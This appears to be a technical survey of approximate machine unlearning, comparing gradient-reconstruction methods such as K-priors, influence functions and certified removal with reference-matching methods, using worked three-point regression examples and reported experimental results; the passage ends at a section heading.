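# Approximate machine unlearning: reconstructing gradients versus matching a reference distribution

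## What removing data from a model means, and two ways to approximate it

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of particular training examples from a model after training. This is harder than deleting the examples from a database because training spreads each example's contribution across the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the model's outputs. No known method reliably identifies which part of a weight came from which example.

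A 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, gave entrants a network that guesses people's ages from photographs of their faces. Entrants had to suppose that some of the people in the training photographs had asked for their data to be removed. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), which reports the results, calls the network trained on all the photographs the *original model*. The photographs of the people who asked for removal are the *forget set*, and the rest are the *retain set*. Training from scratch on the retain set alone produces a *retrained model*, the standard against which researchers judge removal. Some methods also need a *held-out set* of photographs from the same source that were never used in training.

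Developers usually want to remove data from a model for legal reasons. As Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) explain in *Machine Unlearning*, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model may have memorised that data. Developers also want to remove examples that prove wrong, outdated or harmful, including any that an attacker planted.

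### The retrained model as the standard

A model should generally do about as well on examples it has forgotten as on other examples it never saw. In *KGA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), two models retrained without the forget set showed this pattern. For a model that sorts contract provisions into categories, retraining lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) on the forget set from 98.2 to 95.5, close to the retrained model's 96.2 on ordinary test data. The change was larger for a German-to-English translation model. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 47.2 to 31.5 on the forget set, while the retrained model scored 28.6 on test data.

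The result is different when the forget set is an entire class. In an experiment on handwritten digits in *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026), the original network recognised 98.8% of threes, while networks retrained without any threes recognised none. So the right behaviour after removal depends on how much a model can learn about the removed examples from the retain set, which is hard to know without retraining.

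Retraining is also the simplest form of *exact unlearning*, which removes the forget set's influence completely. It takes as much computation as the first training run, or nearly. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this with SISA, which splits the training data into separate shards, trains one network on each and combines their predictions by vote. A deletion then requires retraining only the network whose shard held the example, starting from a copy saved before it was trained on that example. With 20 shards, this was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of purchases and lowered accuracy by under two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it was only 1.36 times faster and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points, though starting from networks already trained on other data recovered most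 of the lost accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that if the forget set has examples in every shard, every network must be retrained, which takes as much computation as full retraining.

In *approximate unlearning*, the developer alters the original model until it resembles one retrained without the removed data. This takes much less time than retraining, and the competition allowed roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

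### Why the standard is a distribution, and what epsilon measures

"Resembles a retrained one" hides a complication. Training a neural network is random. The weights start at random values, and the algorithm takes the examples in small batches in random order, so two runs on the same data end in two different sets of weights. There is no single retrained model to compare with. Bourtoule and colleagues draw the consequence in both directions: two models with different weights may have learned from the same data, and two models trained on different data may happen to have the same weights. Inspecting one model's weights therefore cannot settle where they came from. What one can compare is how likely each procedure is to produce a given model, and Bourtoule and colleagues say that a mechanism achieves unlearning when training followed by unlearning gives exactly the same distribution of models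 as training without the data. (For some simple models, such as linear classifiers with a unique solution, the distribution shrinks to a point and the complication disappears.)

A weaker requirement, *ε-certified removal*, allows the two distributions to differ by a bounded factor. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set, A for the training algorithm and U for the unlearning procedure. Then, in the form that Wang and colleagues give, for every D, every F and every set T of possible models,

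e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[U(D, F, A(D)) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε.

The numerator is the probability that unlearning produces a model in T, and the denominator is the same probability for retraining. With ε = 0, the ratio is always 1 and unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1, any set of models is at most about 10.5% more likely, and at most about 9.5% less likely, after unlearning than after retraining. The guarantee is much weaker with ε = 1, where the ratio can be anywhere from about 0.37 to 2.72.

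Triantafillou and colleagues use a looser version for the competition. It adds a small allowance δ to each side, so that very rare models can exceed the ratio bound, and it applies to one fixed dataset and forget set. They also interpret the definition in terms of someone who receives a model and has to decide whether it came from unlearning or from retraining. If ε and δ are both small, no decision rule can keep both kinds of error rare, however much computing power it uses.

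A certificate requires a proof, which most approximate methods lack, so their theoretical ε and δ are unknown. Researchers instead show by experiment that the altered model behaves like retrained ones. This evidence is weaker than a proof, and most work on deep networks relies on it.

### Loss, curvature, divergence and membership

A *loss* is a number that is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer and high when it does not. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training consists of many small moves against the gradient. Since the total loss is a sum over examples, its gradient is a sum too:

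∇L(all data) = ∇L(retain set) + ∇L(forget set).

If training has reached a minimum, the left side is zero, so the retain set's gradient at the old weights is the exact opposite of the forget set's. Once the forget set is removed, gradient descent on the retain set's loss therefore begins by increasing the forget set's loss, and the forget set's gradient gives the initial direction of the correction.

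How far to go depends on the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Where the loss curves steeply, a short move brings the gradient back to zero; where it is nearly flat, the same gradient calls for a long one. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the effect of removing one example z out of n as a change in the weights of

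(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where H is the average Hessian over the training data. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries.

Comparing outputs needs a different tool. A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one per class, and the *KL divergence* measures how far one such list p is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The KL divergence is zero when the two lists of probabilities agree, and otherwise its value generally depends on their order. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.5), KL(p ‖ q) is 0.37 and KL(q ‖ p) is 0.51. Two methods that minimise the KL divergence to the same target can therefore change a model in somewhat different ways if they use opposite orders.

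*Membership inference* is an attack on models that researchers also use to test unlearning. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. They trained a second model to do this, using the differences between a model's predictions on examples it trained on and its predictions on others. After successful unlearning, the attack should identify the forget set no better than it does against a retrained model. *Forgetting by Rewriting* argues, however, that output scores cannot prove removal.

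### Two families of methods

Wang and colleagues distinguished the two approaches when they introduced their own method, KGA. They wrote that earlier work either "tries to recover gradients" or forces the model's outputs toward one specific distribution, whereas KGA matches the difference between two pairs of models. They were describing methods from 2021 and 2022, but the division still fits newer ones well.

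*Gradient reconstruction* works on the weights. If the developer knew the gradient of the retain set's loss at any setting of the weights, ordinary training steps would lead to a solution without the forget set. The methods differ in how they obtain that gradient or a substitute for it. Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, use a construction called a K-prior to rebuild the gradient of the old training objective from the original model and a small memory of inputs, then subtract the removed example's contribution. Koh and Liang's method estimates the new weights in a single step by correcting the removed data's gradient for curvature. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, store the gradient of the full loss when training ends. Subtracting the retain set's gradient from it gives the forget set's gradient, even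 after the developer has deleted the forget set.

| Gradient reconstruction | What it matches | On which data | What must be available | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-prior | Gradient of the old training objective | Inputs in the memory set | Original model, memory set, forget set | Original weights are at a minimum; the memory represents the training inputs well |
| Curvature-corrected step | Weights that retraining would reach | Forget set for the gradient, training data for the Hessian | Original model and both kinds of data | Original weights are at a minimum; the loss is smooth and strictly convex; the change is small |
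| Stored gradient | Gradient of the forget set's loss | Retain set | Original model, retain set, stored gradient | The loss is a sum over examples; the stored gradient belongs to the current weights |

*Reference matching* works on the outputs. The developer chooses a reference distribution q, a list of class probabilities that the model ought to give for the removed examples, and trains it to do so. A second term keeps performance up on the retain set. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, minimise

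λ₁ · (average of KL(q ‖ model's prediction) over the forget set) + λ₂ · (average loss on the retain set),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two. They also name the ideal reference, which is the retrained model's own prediction on each removed example. Nobody has that without retraining, so every method in the family needs a stand-in. Some use equal probabilities for all classes, or labels drawn at random. The method called Bad Teacher, in the description that *RULER* (2026) gives, trains the model to match a randomly initialised network on the forget set. Mirlach and colleagues average the original model's predictions over held-out examples with the same mix of classes as the examples to be removed.

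| Reference matching | What it matches | On which data | What must be available | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform or random labels | A target fixed by hand or by chance | Forget set | Original model, forget set, usually retain data | A retrained model would be undecided, or arbitrary, about the removed examples |
| Untrained network | Outputs of a network with random weights | Forget set | As above, plus the random network | A retrained model would treat the removed examples as an untrained one does |
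| Held-out average | Original model's average output on unseen examples | Forget set | As above, plus labelled held-out data | A retrained model would treat the removed examples like unseen ones of the same classes |

The assumptions listed in the tables for gradient reconstruction concern the mathematics of training. Where they hold exactly, as they can for some simple models, following the reconstructed gradient leads to the retrained weights and therefore to the retrained model's behaviour on every input. Deep networks violate several of them. Reference matching needs neither a convex loss nor a Hessian, so it is easy to apply to almost any network, but it relies on a guess about how a retrained model would behave. The contract and translation results above are evidence against the cruder guesses, since those retrained models performed nearly as well on the removed examples as on other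 unseen text. Even a correct guess constrains the outputs only on the forget set, whereas the ε definition applies to the whole model.

The two families share one technique, *prediction matching*, which penalises differences between two models' outputs at chosen inputs. A K-prior combines this penalty with a *weight prior*, which grows as the weights move away from their old values. Its prediction penalty uses the original model's outputs at the remembered inputs as the target, to preserve what the model learned from the old data. A separate term produces the forgetting by subtracting the removed example's loss. Reference matching instead applies the prediction penalty to the removed examples themselves, with a target that deliberately differs from the original model's predictions. The choice of target defines what counts as forgetting.

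## Exact removal in linear models by reconstructing the training gradient

Khan and Swaroop proved that a K-prior exactly reconstructs the old training gradient for *generalized linear models*, which include linear and logistic regression. Such a model computes a list of features φᵢ from each input, and the features stay fixed during training. It then forms the weighted sum fᵢ = φᵢᵀw, where w is the vector of weights, and a function h turns the sum into a prediction. In linear regression, h leaves the sum unchanged. In logistic regression, which sorts examples into two classes, h is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a probability.

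### The K-prior and its gradient

In these models the loss on one example has the form, up to a constant,

ℓ(y, h(f)) = −y f + A(f),

where y is the label and A is a convex function whose slope is h. Half the squared error fits this form, and so does the usual loss for logistic regression. The gradient is the features multiplied by the prediction error:

∇ℓ(yᵢ, h(fᵢ)) = φᵢ [h(fᵢ) − yᵢ].

The original training run minimises the total loss plus a penalty on large weights,

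J(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, h(fᵢ(w))) + ½δ‖w‖²,

where δ > 0 is the strength of the penalty. Call the minimum w\*. The K-prior has nearly the same form:

K(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(h(fᵢ(w\*)), h(fᵢ(w))) + ½δ‖w − w\*‖²,

with the sum running over the inputs in the memory set. There are two changes. The original model's prediction h(fᵢ(w\*)) takes the place of the label yᵢ, which gives the prediction matching. The penalty now pulls the weights toward w\* instead of toward zero, which makes it a weight prior. The developer needs the old inputs and the old model to compute K, but not the old labels.

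Suppose the memory set contains every training input. Since the loss gradient is features times error, the gradient of the K-prior is

∇K(w) = Σᵢ φᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − h(fᵢ(w\*))] + δ(w − w\*).

Adding and subtracting each label yᵢ inside the sum splits this into two parts:

∇K(w) = { Σᵢ φᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − yᵢ] + δw } − { Σᵢ φᵢ [h(fᵢ(w\*)) − yᵢ] + δw\* }.

The first part is the gradient of the old objective at w, and the second is the gradient of the same objective at w\*, so ∇K(w) = ∇J(w) − ∇J(w\*). Because the old weights w\* minimize J, ∇J(w\*) = 0, and therefore ∇K(w) = ∇J(w) for every w, however far from w\*.

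If training stopped early, ∇J(w\*) is not zero and the reconstructed gradient is off by the same amount at every w. The proof also requires the features φᵢ to be the same at w and w\*, which holds for a linear model but not for a neural network.

### The removal theorem

To remove example k, Khan and Swaroop minimise the K-prior minus that example's loss:

ŵ = argmin over w of K(w) − ℓ(yₖ, h(fₖ(w))).

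They prove that when the memory set contains every training input, ŵ equals the weights that retraining without example k would produce. This follows from the gradient result. K and J have the same gradient, so they still have the same gradient after subtracting the loss on example k from both. J minus that loss is the retraining objective, which has a single minimum because δ > 0, so both procedures reach the same weights.

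The theorem does not save computation by itself. Khan and Swaroop acknowledge that remembering every input may be as slow as full retraining. The hope is that, in practice, remembering a small subset of the inputs gives nearly the same gradient.

A developer can also perform exact removals one after another. The new weights minimize the retain set's objective, so the developer can build a new K-prior around them for the next request. Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026), in *Coherent Information Deletion*, require this property of Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over weights instead of one setting. Removing two pieces of data in turn must give the same result as removing both at once. A K-prior with limited memory loses this guarantee, because its answer is not an exact minimum and the next removal starts from slightly wrong weights.

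### A regression with three points

A model with one weight is small enough to check by hand. We can fit the line y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 4), using half the squared error and δ = 1. The point to remove is (1, 4), which lies well above the line through the other two.

The squared inputs sum to 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and the products xy sum to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The gradient of the old objective is therefore (6 + 1)w − 9, so the original weight is 9/7, or about 1.286. Without (1, 4) the gradient is 6w − 5, so the retrained weight is 5/6, or about 0.833.

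With all three inputs in memory, the K-prior's gradient is 6(w − 9/7) + (w − 9/7) = 7w − 9, which is the old gradient. Subtracting the gradient of the removed point's loss, w − 4, leaves 6w − 5. This is zero at w = 5/6, so the K-prior recovers the retrained weight exactly.

For a smaller memory, let S be the sum of the squares of the remembered inputs. The gradient of the removal objective is then

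S(w − 9/7) + 19/7,

and its minimum is at w = 9/7 − 19/(7S). The 19/7 is the push from the removed point, and it is the same whatever the memory contains. S measures how strongly the remembered predictions resist that push.

| Inputs in memory | S | Weight after removal | Distance from 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 | 0 |
| 2 and the removed input | 5 | 26/35 ≈ 0.743 | 0.090 |
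| 2 only | 4 | 17/28 ≈ 0.607 | 0.226 |
| None | 0 | No minimum | Unbounded |

With the smaller memories here, the weight moves past its retrained value because too little of the old data remains to limit the change. The update therefore overcorrects for the removed point rather than leaving some of its influence behind. With no memory, the objective is a straight line with slope 19/7, so the weight can decrease without limit.

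The objective is unbounded because subtracting the removed point's loss also subtracts its curvature of 1, which cancels the weight prior's curvature of 1. Montcho and colleagues state the corresponding condition for Bayesian models, where removal means dividing the distribution over weights by the removed data's likelihood. The result is a valid distribution only if its integral is finite. If the weight prior alone were used as the distribution over weights in the three-point example, dividing by the likelihood of (1, 4) would leave an exponential with an infinite integral.

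In logistic regression, the objective always has a minimum, because the loss grows at most linearly with the weights and the quadratic weight prior eventually outgrows it. That minimum can still be in the wrong place if the memory is small.

The table also shows why it helps to keep the removed input in memory while the removal takes place. The prediction-matching term for example k and the subtracted loss for example k contain the same convex function A, which cancels:

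ℓ(h(fₖ(w\*)), h(fₖ(w))) − ℓ(yₖ, h(fₖ(w))) = [yₖ − h(fₖ(w\*))] fₖ(w).

The only remaining term is linear in the weights, so the removed example pushes the solution in one direction without adding downward curvature to the objective. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (Khan, 2025) derives a Bayesian version of this rearrangement, in which the K-prior is a special case of a broader method. Keeping only the removed input in memory is not enough. S is then 1 and the weight drops to −10/7, so the objective has a minimum but the fitted line slopes the wrong way. Other inputs must also be in memory to keep the weight from moving too far.

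Exact removal also requires the old weights to be a minimum. If the original run had stopped at 1.2 instead of 9/7, removal would give 11/15, or about 0.733, even with all three inputs in memory. The error of 0.086 in the original weight would grow to 0.1 after removal.

### The error of a limited memory and the choice of inputs

When the memory set leaves out some training inputs, the reconstructed gradient lacks their terms. The difference between the true gradient and the K-prior's gradient is

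e(w) = Σ φᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − h(fᵢ(w\*))], summed over the inputs left out.

An omitted input contributes a large error if its features are large and the new model's prediction for it differs a lot from the old model's. The best inputs to remember would be those whose predictions are going to change most. Nobody knows which these are before finding the new weights, so Khan and Swaroop approximate the change in each prediction by its slope at the old weights:

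e(w) ≈ G (w − w\*), where G = Σ h′(fᵢ(w\*)) φᵢφᵢᵀ over the inputs left out.

G is the leftover curvature, the part of the old loss's curvature that the memory does not represent. In linear regression h′ is always 1, so the approximation is exact. If the memory in the three-point example holds only the input 2, the leftover curvature is 1 + 1 = 2 and the error is 2(w − 9/7).

The error would be zero if G had no effect along the direction in which the weights will move. Since that direction changes during training, Khan and Swaroop suggest keeping the examples that account for the largest eigenvalues of the full curvature matrix, so that only weakly curved directions remain. Matrix-sketching methods can do this approximately. Their experiments use a simpler rule that takes less computation and keeps the inputs with the highest h′(fᵢ(w\*)).

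In logistic regression, h′ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the model classifies an input with 99% confidence. The rule therefore fills the memory with examples near the decision boundary, where a small change in the weights changes the prediction most. Applying the rule takes one pass of the data through the model.

The low-compute rule ignores the size of the features, although it affects the error, and can fill the memory with near-copies of one ambiguous example while leaving other directions uncovered. In linear regression, it cannot rank the inputs. How much the rule helps probably depends on the task. Khan and Swaroop say that memories chosen at random often did much worse, but in a side experiment on adding data, a related method that trained on the true labels did about equally well with random examples and with examples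 chosen by the rule.

### Why soft predictions can beat true labels

An alternative to a K-prior is *replay*, which trains on a few old examples kept with their true labels. Khan and Swaroop expected K-priors to do better with the same amount of memory, because the original model's predictions are "soft labels" that may contain more information than the true ones. For example, a predicted probability of 0.7 that an image is "even" indicates both its likely class and how close it lies to the decision boundary, which the model learned from the whole training set.

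The error formula gives a more exact reason. Each missing term in the K-prior's gradient is the change in a prediction since the original training, so the error is zero at w\* and grows as the weights move away. Replay's missing terms have the form φᵢ [h(fᵢ(w)) − yᵢ], which compares predictions with labels, and they generally do not sum to zero at w\*. In the three-point example with nothing removed, a K-prior that remembers only the input 2 keeps the weight at the correct value, 9/7. Replay on the point (2, 2) with the same penalty moves it to 4/5, because nothing represents the other two points.

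The K-prior's advantage over replay depends on how far the weights have to move. Suppose the developer removes (1, 1), which agrees fairly well with the original line. Retraining gives 4/3, or about 1.333. The K-prior that remembers only the input 2 gives 1.357, while replay gives 0.8. But replay works better when the developer removes (1, 4). Its 0.8 is much closer to the retrained value of 5/6 than the K-prior's 0.607, because (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on the same line, so fitting one gives nearly the same result as fitting both. The argument for soft predictions is therefore strongest when the removed data changed the original model only a little and the memory is a small part of the remaining data, and close to its weakest when the removed point is an outlier in a tiny dataset.

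### Removals in logistic regression

Khan and Swaroop tested removal in two logistic regressions in 2021, comparing the K-prior with full retraining and with replay from the same memory.

The first experiment used UCI Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income. Each of 10 runs started with 1,610 randomly drawn training examples and removed the 100 (about 6%) with the highest h′, the ones the original model was least certain about. K-priors stayed very close to full retraining even when the memory held only 2% of the past data, or about 32 examples.

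The second was harder. The model had to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones in the USPS dataset, which has 7,291 training images. Khan and Swaroop removed every 8 rather than scattered examples. The K-prior needed 5% of the past data, about 365 images, to keep accuracy close to 90%, while replay needed 10%.

Another experiment on USPS tested whether the weight prior matters by replacing the penalty ½δ‖w − w\*‖² with the ordinary ½δ‖w‖². Performance was worse in every case. This is expected from the derivation, because without w\* in the penalty the reconstructed gradient is off by the constant δw\*. In the three-point example, this mistake would give 13/21 (about 0.619) instead of 5/6, even with all the inputs in memory.

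These results support the claims that a small memory can be enough in linear models and that it works better with soft predictions than with true labels. They are weaker evidence of removal because they compare accuracy, and an original model that had forgotten nothing could also be accurate. The distance between the K-prior's weights and the retrained weights would measure removal more directly, and it is easy to compute in models this small.

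### More compact memories

In the three-point example, remembering only the input 2 fails because S is 4 instead of 6. If the developer multiplies that input's term in the K-prior by 1.5, S becomes 6 and removal again gives 5/6. A single input of 1 with its term multiplied by 6 also works, so one number besides the old weight is enough to replace all three inputs.

Khan and Swaroop generalised this idea. Prediction matching does not use labels, so the remembered inputs can be the *singular vectors* of the feature matrix, the independent directions in which the data vary, instead of real examples. The number of these directions is the rank of the matrix, which cannot exceed the number of features however many examples there are. With suitable multipliers, a memory of this size reconstructs the gradient exactly. If the memory keeps only the strongest directions, the error depends on the singular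 values of those left out.

For logistic regression, this is an existence result and does not give a usable method, because the right multipliers change with the weights and recomputing them requires all the old inputs, which the memory was meant to replace.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression*, look for a practical substitute. They fix the multipliers and learn the memory vectors, choosing both so that the K-prior's curvature matches that of the real loss at the current weights. In linear regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so matching it at one point matches it at every point, and the reconstruction can be exact. In logistic regression the match holds only at the weights where they compute it, and the reconstructed gradient becomes less accurate as the weights move away.

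They tested the method on *continual learning*, in which a model learns a series of tasks without full access to the earlier data. One experiment trained a logistic regression on features from a pre-trained image model, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet arriving in 10 groups. A memory equivalent to 0.3% of the data gave 60% accuracy, against 30% for replay. At 2%, the accuracy was 74%, close to the 77.6% from training on everything at once. These results are good evidence that learned memories hold more than stored examples do, but none of the experiments removed data. For removal, the developer would also have to take the forget set's share out of the memory as well as the weights, because a learned memory vector blends many inputs, including those of people who may later ask for deletion.

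A developer can also store the curvature. Khan shows that if the weight prior includes the full curvature matrix, linear regression needs no remembered past inputs, because the prior already describes the whole loss. For logistic regression, the stored matrix reduces the correction needed from prediction matching but does not eliminate it, because the curvature changes with the weights. Khan and Swaroop saw this effect in an experiment that added the digit 9 to a USPS model trained on the other nine digits, where a weight prior with stored curvature did worse than the K-prior. *Improving Continual Learning by Accurate Gradient Reconstructions of the Past* (Daxberger, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) combines a quadratic weight prior with two kinds of replay and reconstructs gradients more accurately in continual learning.

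For linear regression, *PMF-CL* (2026) gives a provably minimal summary of the loss, up to a constant. The summary stores the directions in which the inputs vary, the singular values for those directions and a matching set of transformed labels. Its size depends on the number of features and the rank, so adding examples enlarges it only if they raise the rank.

Developers who never saved such a summary can still remove data fairly accurately. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, study removal for squared error when only the old estimate, the forget set and a small sample of the remaining data are available. They prove that their method has the smallest worst-case error possible with these inputs, up to constants. The extra error from not retraining depends on the share of data removed and on a bias associated with the forget set. This agrees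 with the three-point example, where removing the outlier was much harder than removing a typical point.

Exact removal appears to be harder for classification. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) cites a proof that exact unlearning for linear classification, under the usual definition, requires storing the entire dataset. This is consistent with the K-prior results, in which the compact memory for logistic regression was exact only if its multipliers could use all the old inputs. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* relaxes the definition and trains on fewer examples, using *selective sampling* to pick out the informative ones as the data arrive. Under mild assumptions, selective sampling can reach the best achievable error from exponentially fewer examples.

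## One-step removal with influence functions and curvature

To reach the retrained weights with a K-prior, a developer minimises a new objective, which usually takes many training steps. A developer who knows the curvature of the loss can try to reach them in a single step. Statisticians developed this idea, called *influence functions*, in the 1970s to estimate how much a single observation affects a fitted model. Koh and Liang adapted it to modern machine learning in 2017.

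### Deriving the update

Suppose the developer removes the forget set gradually. Let J be the old objective, L_F the total loss on the forget set, and t the fraction of that loss removed so far. For each t, the best weights w(t) satisfy

∇J(w(t)) − t ∇L_F(w(t)) = 0.

At t = 0 these are the old weights w\*, and at t = 1 they are the retrained weights. Differentiating with respect to t gives the rate at which the weights move:

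w′(t) = [∇²J − t ∇²L_F]⁻¹ ∇L_F, evaluated at w(t).

The developer knows only the start of this path. The influence-function estimate takes the rate at t = 0, where the bracket is the Hessian H of the full objective, and assumes that it stays the same until t = 1:

new weights = w\* + H⁻¹g, where g = ∇L_F(w\*).

This is Koh and Liang's formula from the first section with sums in place of averages, so the factor 1/n disappears.

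The *Newton step* has a slightly different derivation. It approximates the retain set's objective near w\* by a quadratic and jumps to the minimum of that quadratic. Because ∇J(w\*) = 0, the retain objective's gradient at w\* is −g, and the jump ends at

new weights = w\* + H_R⁻¹g,

where H_R is the Hessian of the remaining data, or H minus the forget set's curvature. The influence function can use the same H for every removal request, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each forget set.

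A cruder update replaces the inverse Hessian with a single number η, the learning rate. The new weights are then w\* + ηg, which is a step of *gradient ascent* on the forget set's loss.

### Three answers for the three-point regression

In the regression from the last section, the original weight is 9/7 and the point to remove is (1, 4), so g = 9/7 − 4 = −19/7. Each update multiplies g by a different number.

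| Update | Multiplier | New weight | Distance from 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining-data Hessian | 1/6 | 5/6 ≈ 0.833 | 0 |
| Full-data Hessian | 1/7 | 44/49 ≈ 0.898 | 0.065 |
| Gradient ascent with a unit step | 1 | −10/7 ≈ −1.429 | 2.262 |

The remaining-data Hessian gives the exact answer because squared error is quadratic, so the approximation behind the Newton step has no error.

A step computed with the full-data Hessian undershoots the solution after removal. In this example, the true path is w(t) = (9 − 4t)/(7 − t), and its slope steepens from −0.388 to −0.528 as the curvature falls from 7 to 6. Extrapolating from the initial slope therefore covers only six sevenths of the distance, and the missing seventh equals the removed point's share of the total curvature.

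A unit step of gradient ascent is the right size only when the curvature is 1. Here the curvature is 6, so the weight moves six times as far as it should. The K-prior whose memory contained only the removed input ended at −10/7 for the same reason.

The shortfall of the full-data Hessian also appears in real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of examples from each dataset. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. The influence function ranked the groups' effects almost correctly, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but it usually underestimated their size, sometimes by a lot. The Newton step was much more accurate. A good ranking is enough to identify the most influential data, but when the goal is removal, an underestimate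 leaves some of the influence in the model. A developer cannot simply scale up the step to compensate, because Koh and colleagues constructed cases where the underestimation does not occur.

### Why gradient ascent has no natural stopping point

Gradient ascent with a step of 1/6 would have given exactly 5/6, but only because the model has one weight and therefore one curvature. With many weights, the loss curves steeply in some directions and barely at all in others, so a learning rate that suits one direction is too large or too small for the rest.

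Repeating the step does not help. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight in the regression goes from 1.286 to 1.014, 0.716 and 0.387. It passes the retrained weight of 5/6 between the first and second steps, and the steps keep growing because the removed point's error increases as the line moves away from it. The forget set's loss has no maximum here and does not identify the retrained weight.

Many methods therefore combine ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. In the regression, this means minimising the retain objective minus the removed point's loss. The gradient is (6w − 5) − (w − 4) = 5w − 1, so the process stops at 0.2, which is further from 5/6 than the original weight was. At 5/6 the retain set's gradient is zero, but ascent on the removed point's loss still pushes the weight down.

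Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues proved in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) that the same thing can happen in logistic regression when the forget set and the retain set are correlated. In some cases even the first step moves the model away from the retrained one, so stopping early cannot help. They also compared 100 altered networks with 100 retrained ones on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Most runs either barely changed the network or badly damaged it. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs came close to retraining, but finding the right learning rate and stopping time required comparing them with the retrained networks.

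Gradient ascent can quickly damage what a model should retain. In *UNO*, a 2025 paper on generative models, 49 ascent steps made a model that draws handwritten digits forget all the other digits along with the digit 1. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still uses gradient ascent, but with a smaller learning rate for the forget set than for the retain set. This makes the process more stable but doesn't give the developer a rule for when to stop.

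### Certified removal

In logistic regression the curvature changes with the weights, so even a Newton step with the remaining-data Hessian misses the retrained weights slightly. Even a small error can reveal information about the removed point. In the three-point regression, the estimate 44/49 leaves a gradient of 19/49 on the retain objective, while a retrained model would have a gradient of zero. Anyone with the remaining data could compute this gradient and infer from its sign that the removed point had pulled the line upward.

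Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, bound this leftover gradient and then hide it with noise. Their method applies to linear models with a convex loss and the penalty ½λn‖w‖², where n is the number of examples. If every input has length at most 1, the leftover gradient r after removing one example satisfies

‖r‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)).

C limits the size of any example's loss gradient, and γ limits how fast the loss's second derivative can change. In logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n − 1)). With 10,001 examples, the bound is 1 when λ = 0.01 and 100 when λ = 0.001. For least squares, γ = 0, so there is no leftover gradient and removal is exact without noise.

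The noise has to go in during the original training. The developer draws a random vector b and adds bᵀw to the training objective. After a removal, the new weights leave a gradient r, which means that

∇L_R(new weights) + b = r,

where L_R is the retain objective without noise. Moving r to the left side shows that the new weights are the exact minimum of the retain objective with noise b − r. Someone who sees only the weights must therefore decide whether the noise was b or b − r. If b comes from a distribution whose density changes by at most a factor of e^ε over a distance of ‖r‖, the two cases are nearly equally likely, and the method satisfies ε-certified removal. The comparison is with a retrained model that also has noise in its objective.

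A larger forget set makes the certificate much harder to obtain. When the developer removes m examples in one batch, the bound grows roughly with m². If the developer removes them one at a time and recomputes the Hessian after each removal, the bound grows only linearly. The developer adds up the bounds from all removals and retrains from scratch once the total exceeds what the noise can hide. Guo and colleagues use a tighter bound computed from the data. In their experiments, it was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound but still well above the true leftover gradient.

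They tested the method on a scene classifier whose features came from a network trained on public images. With ε = 1, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, though the extra penalty and noise lowered its accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. In a separate test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped examples needed the largest updates, which is consistent with the outlier in the three-point regression.

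The certificate covers only the final linear layer. If the feature extractor is also trained on private data, the developer must train it with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one example can affect a model, and add the extractor's ε to the removal step's ε.

These guarantees are strongest when there are many more examples than weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy et al., 2025) studied regression models with roughly as many weights as examples. It showed that under an ε certificate, one Newton step was not enough to keep predictions accurate after removing even a single example, but two steps were. Later that year, *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy et al., 2025) showed that one step is enough with Gaussian noise and a definition of certification suited to it. So the second step appears to have been needed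 because the earlier definition required a lot of noise, not because of a limit of Newton's method.

### What breaks when the assumptions fail

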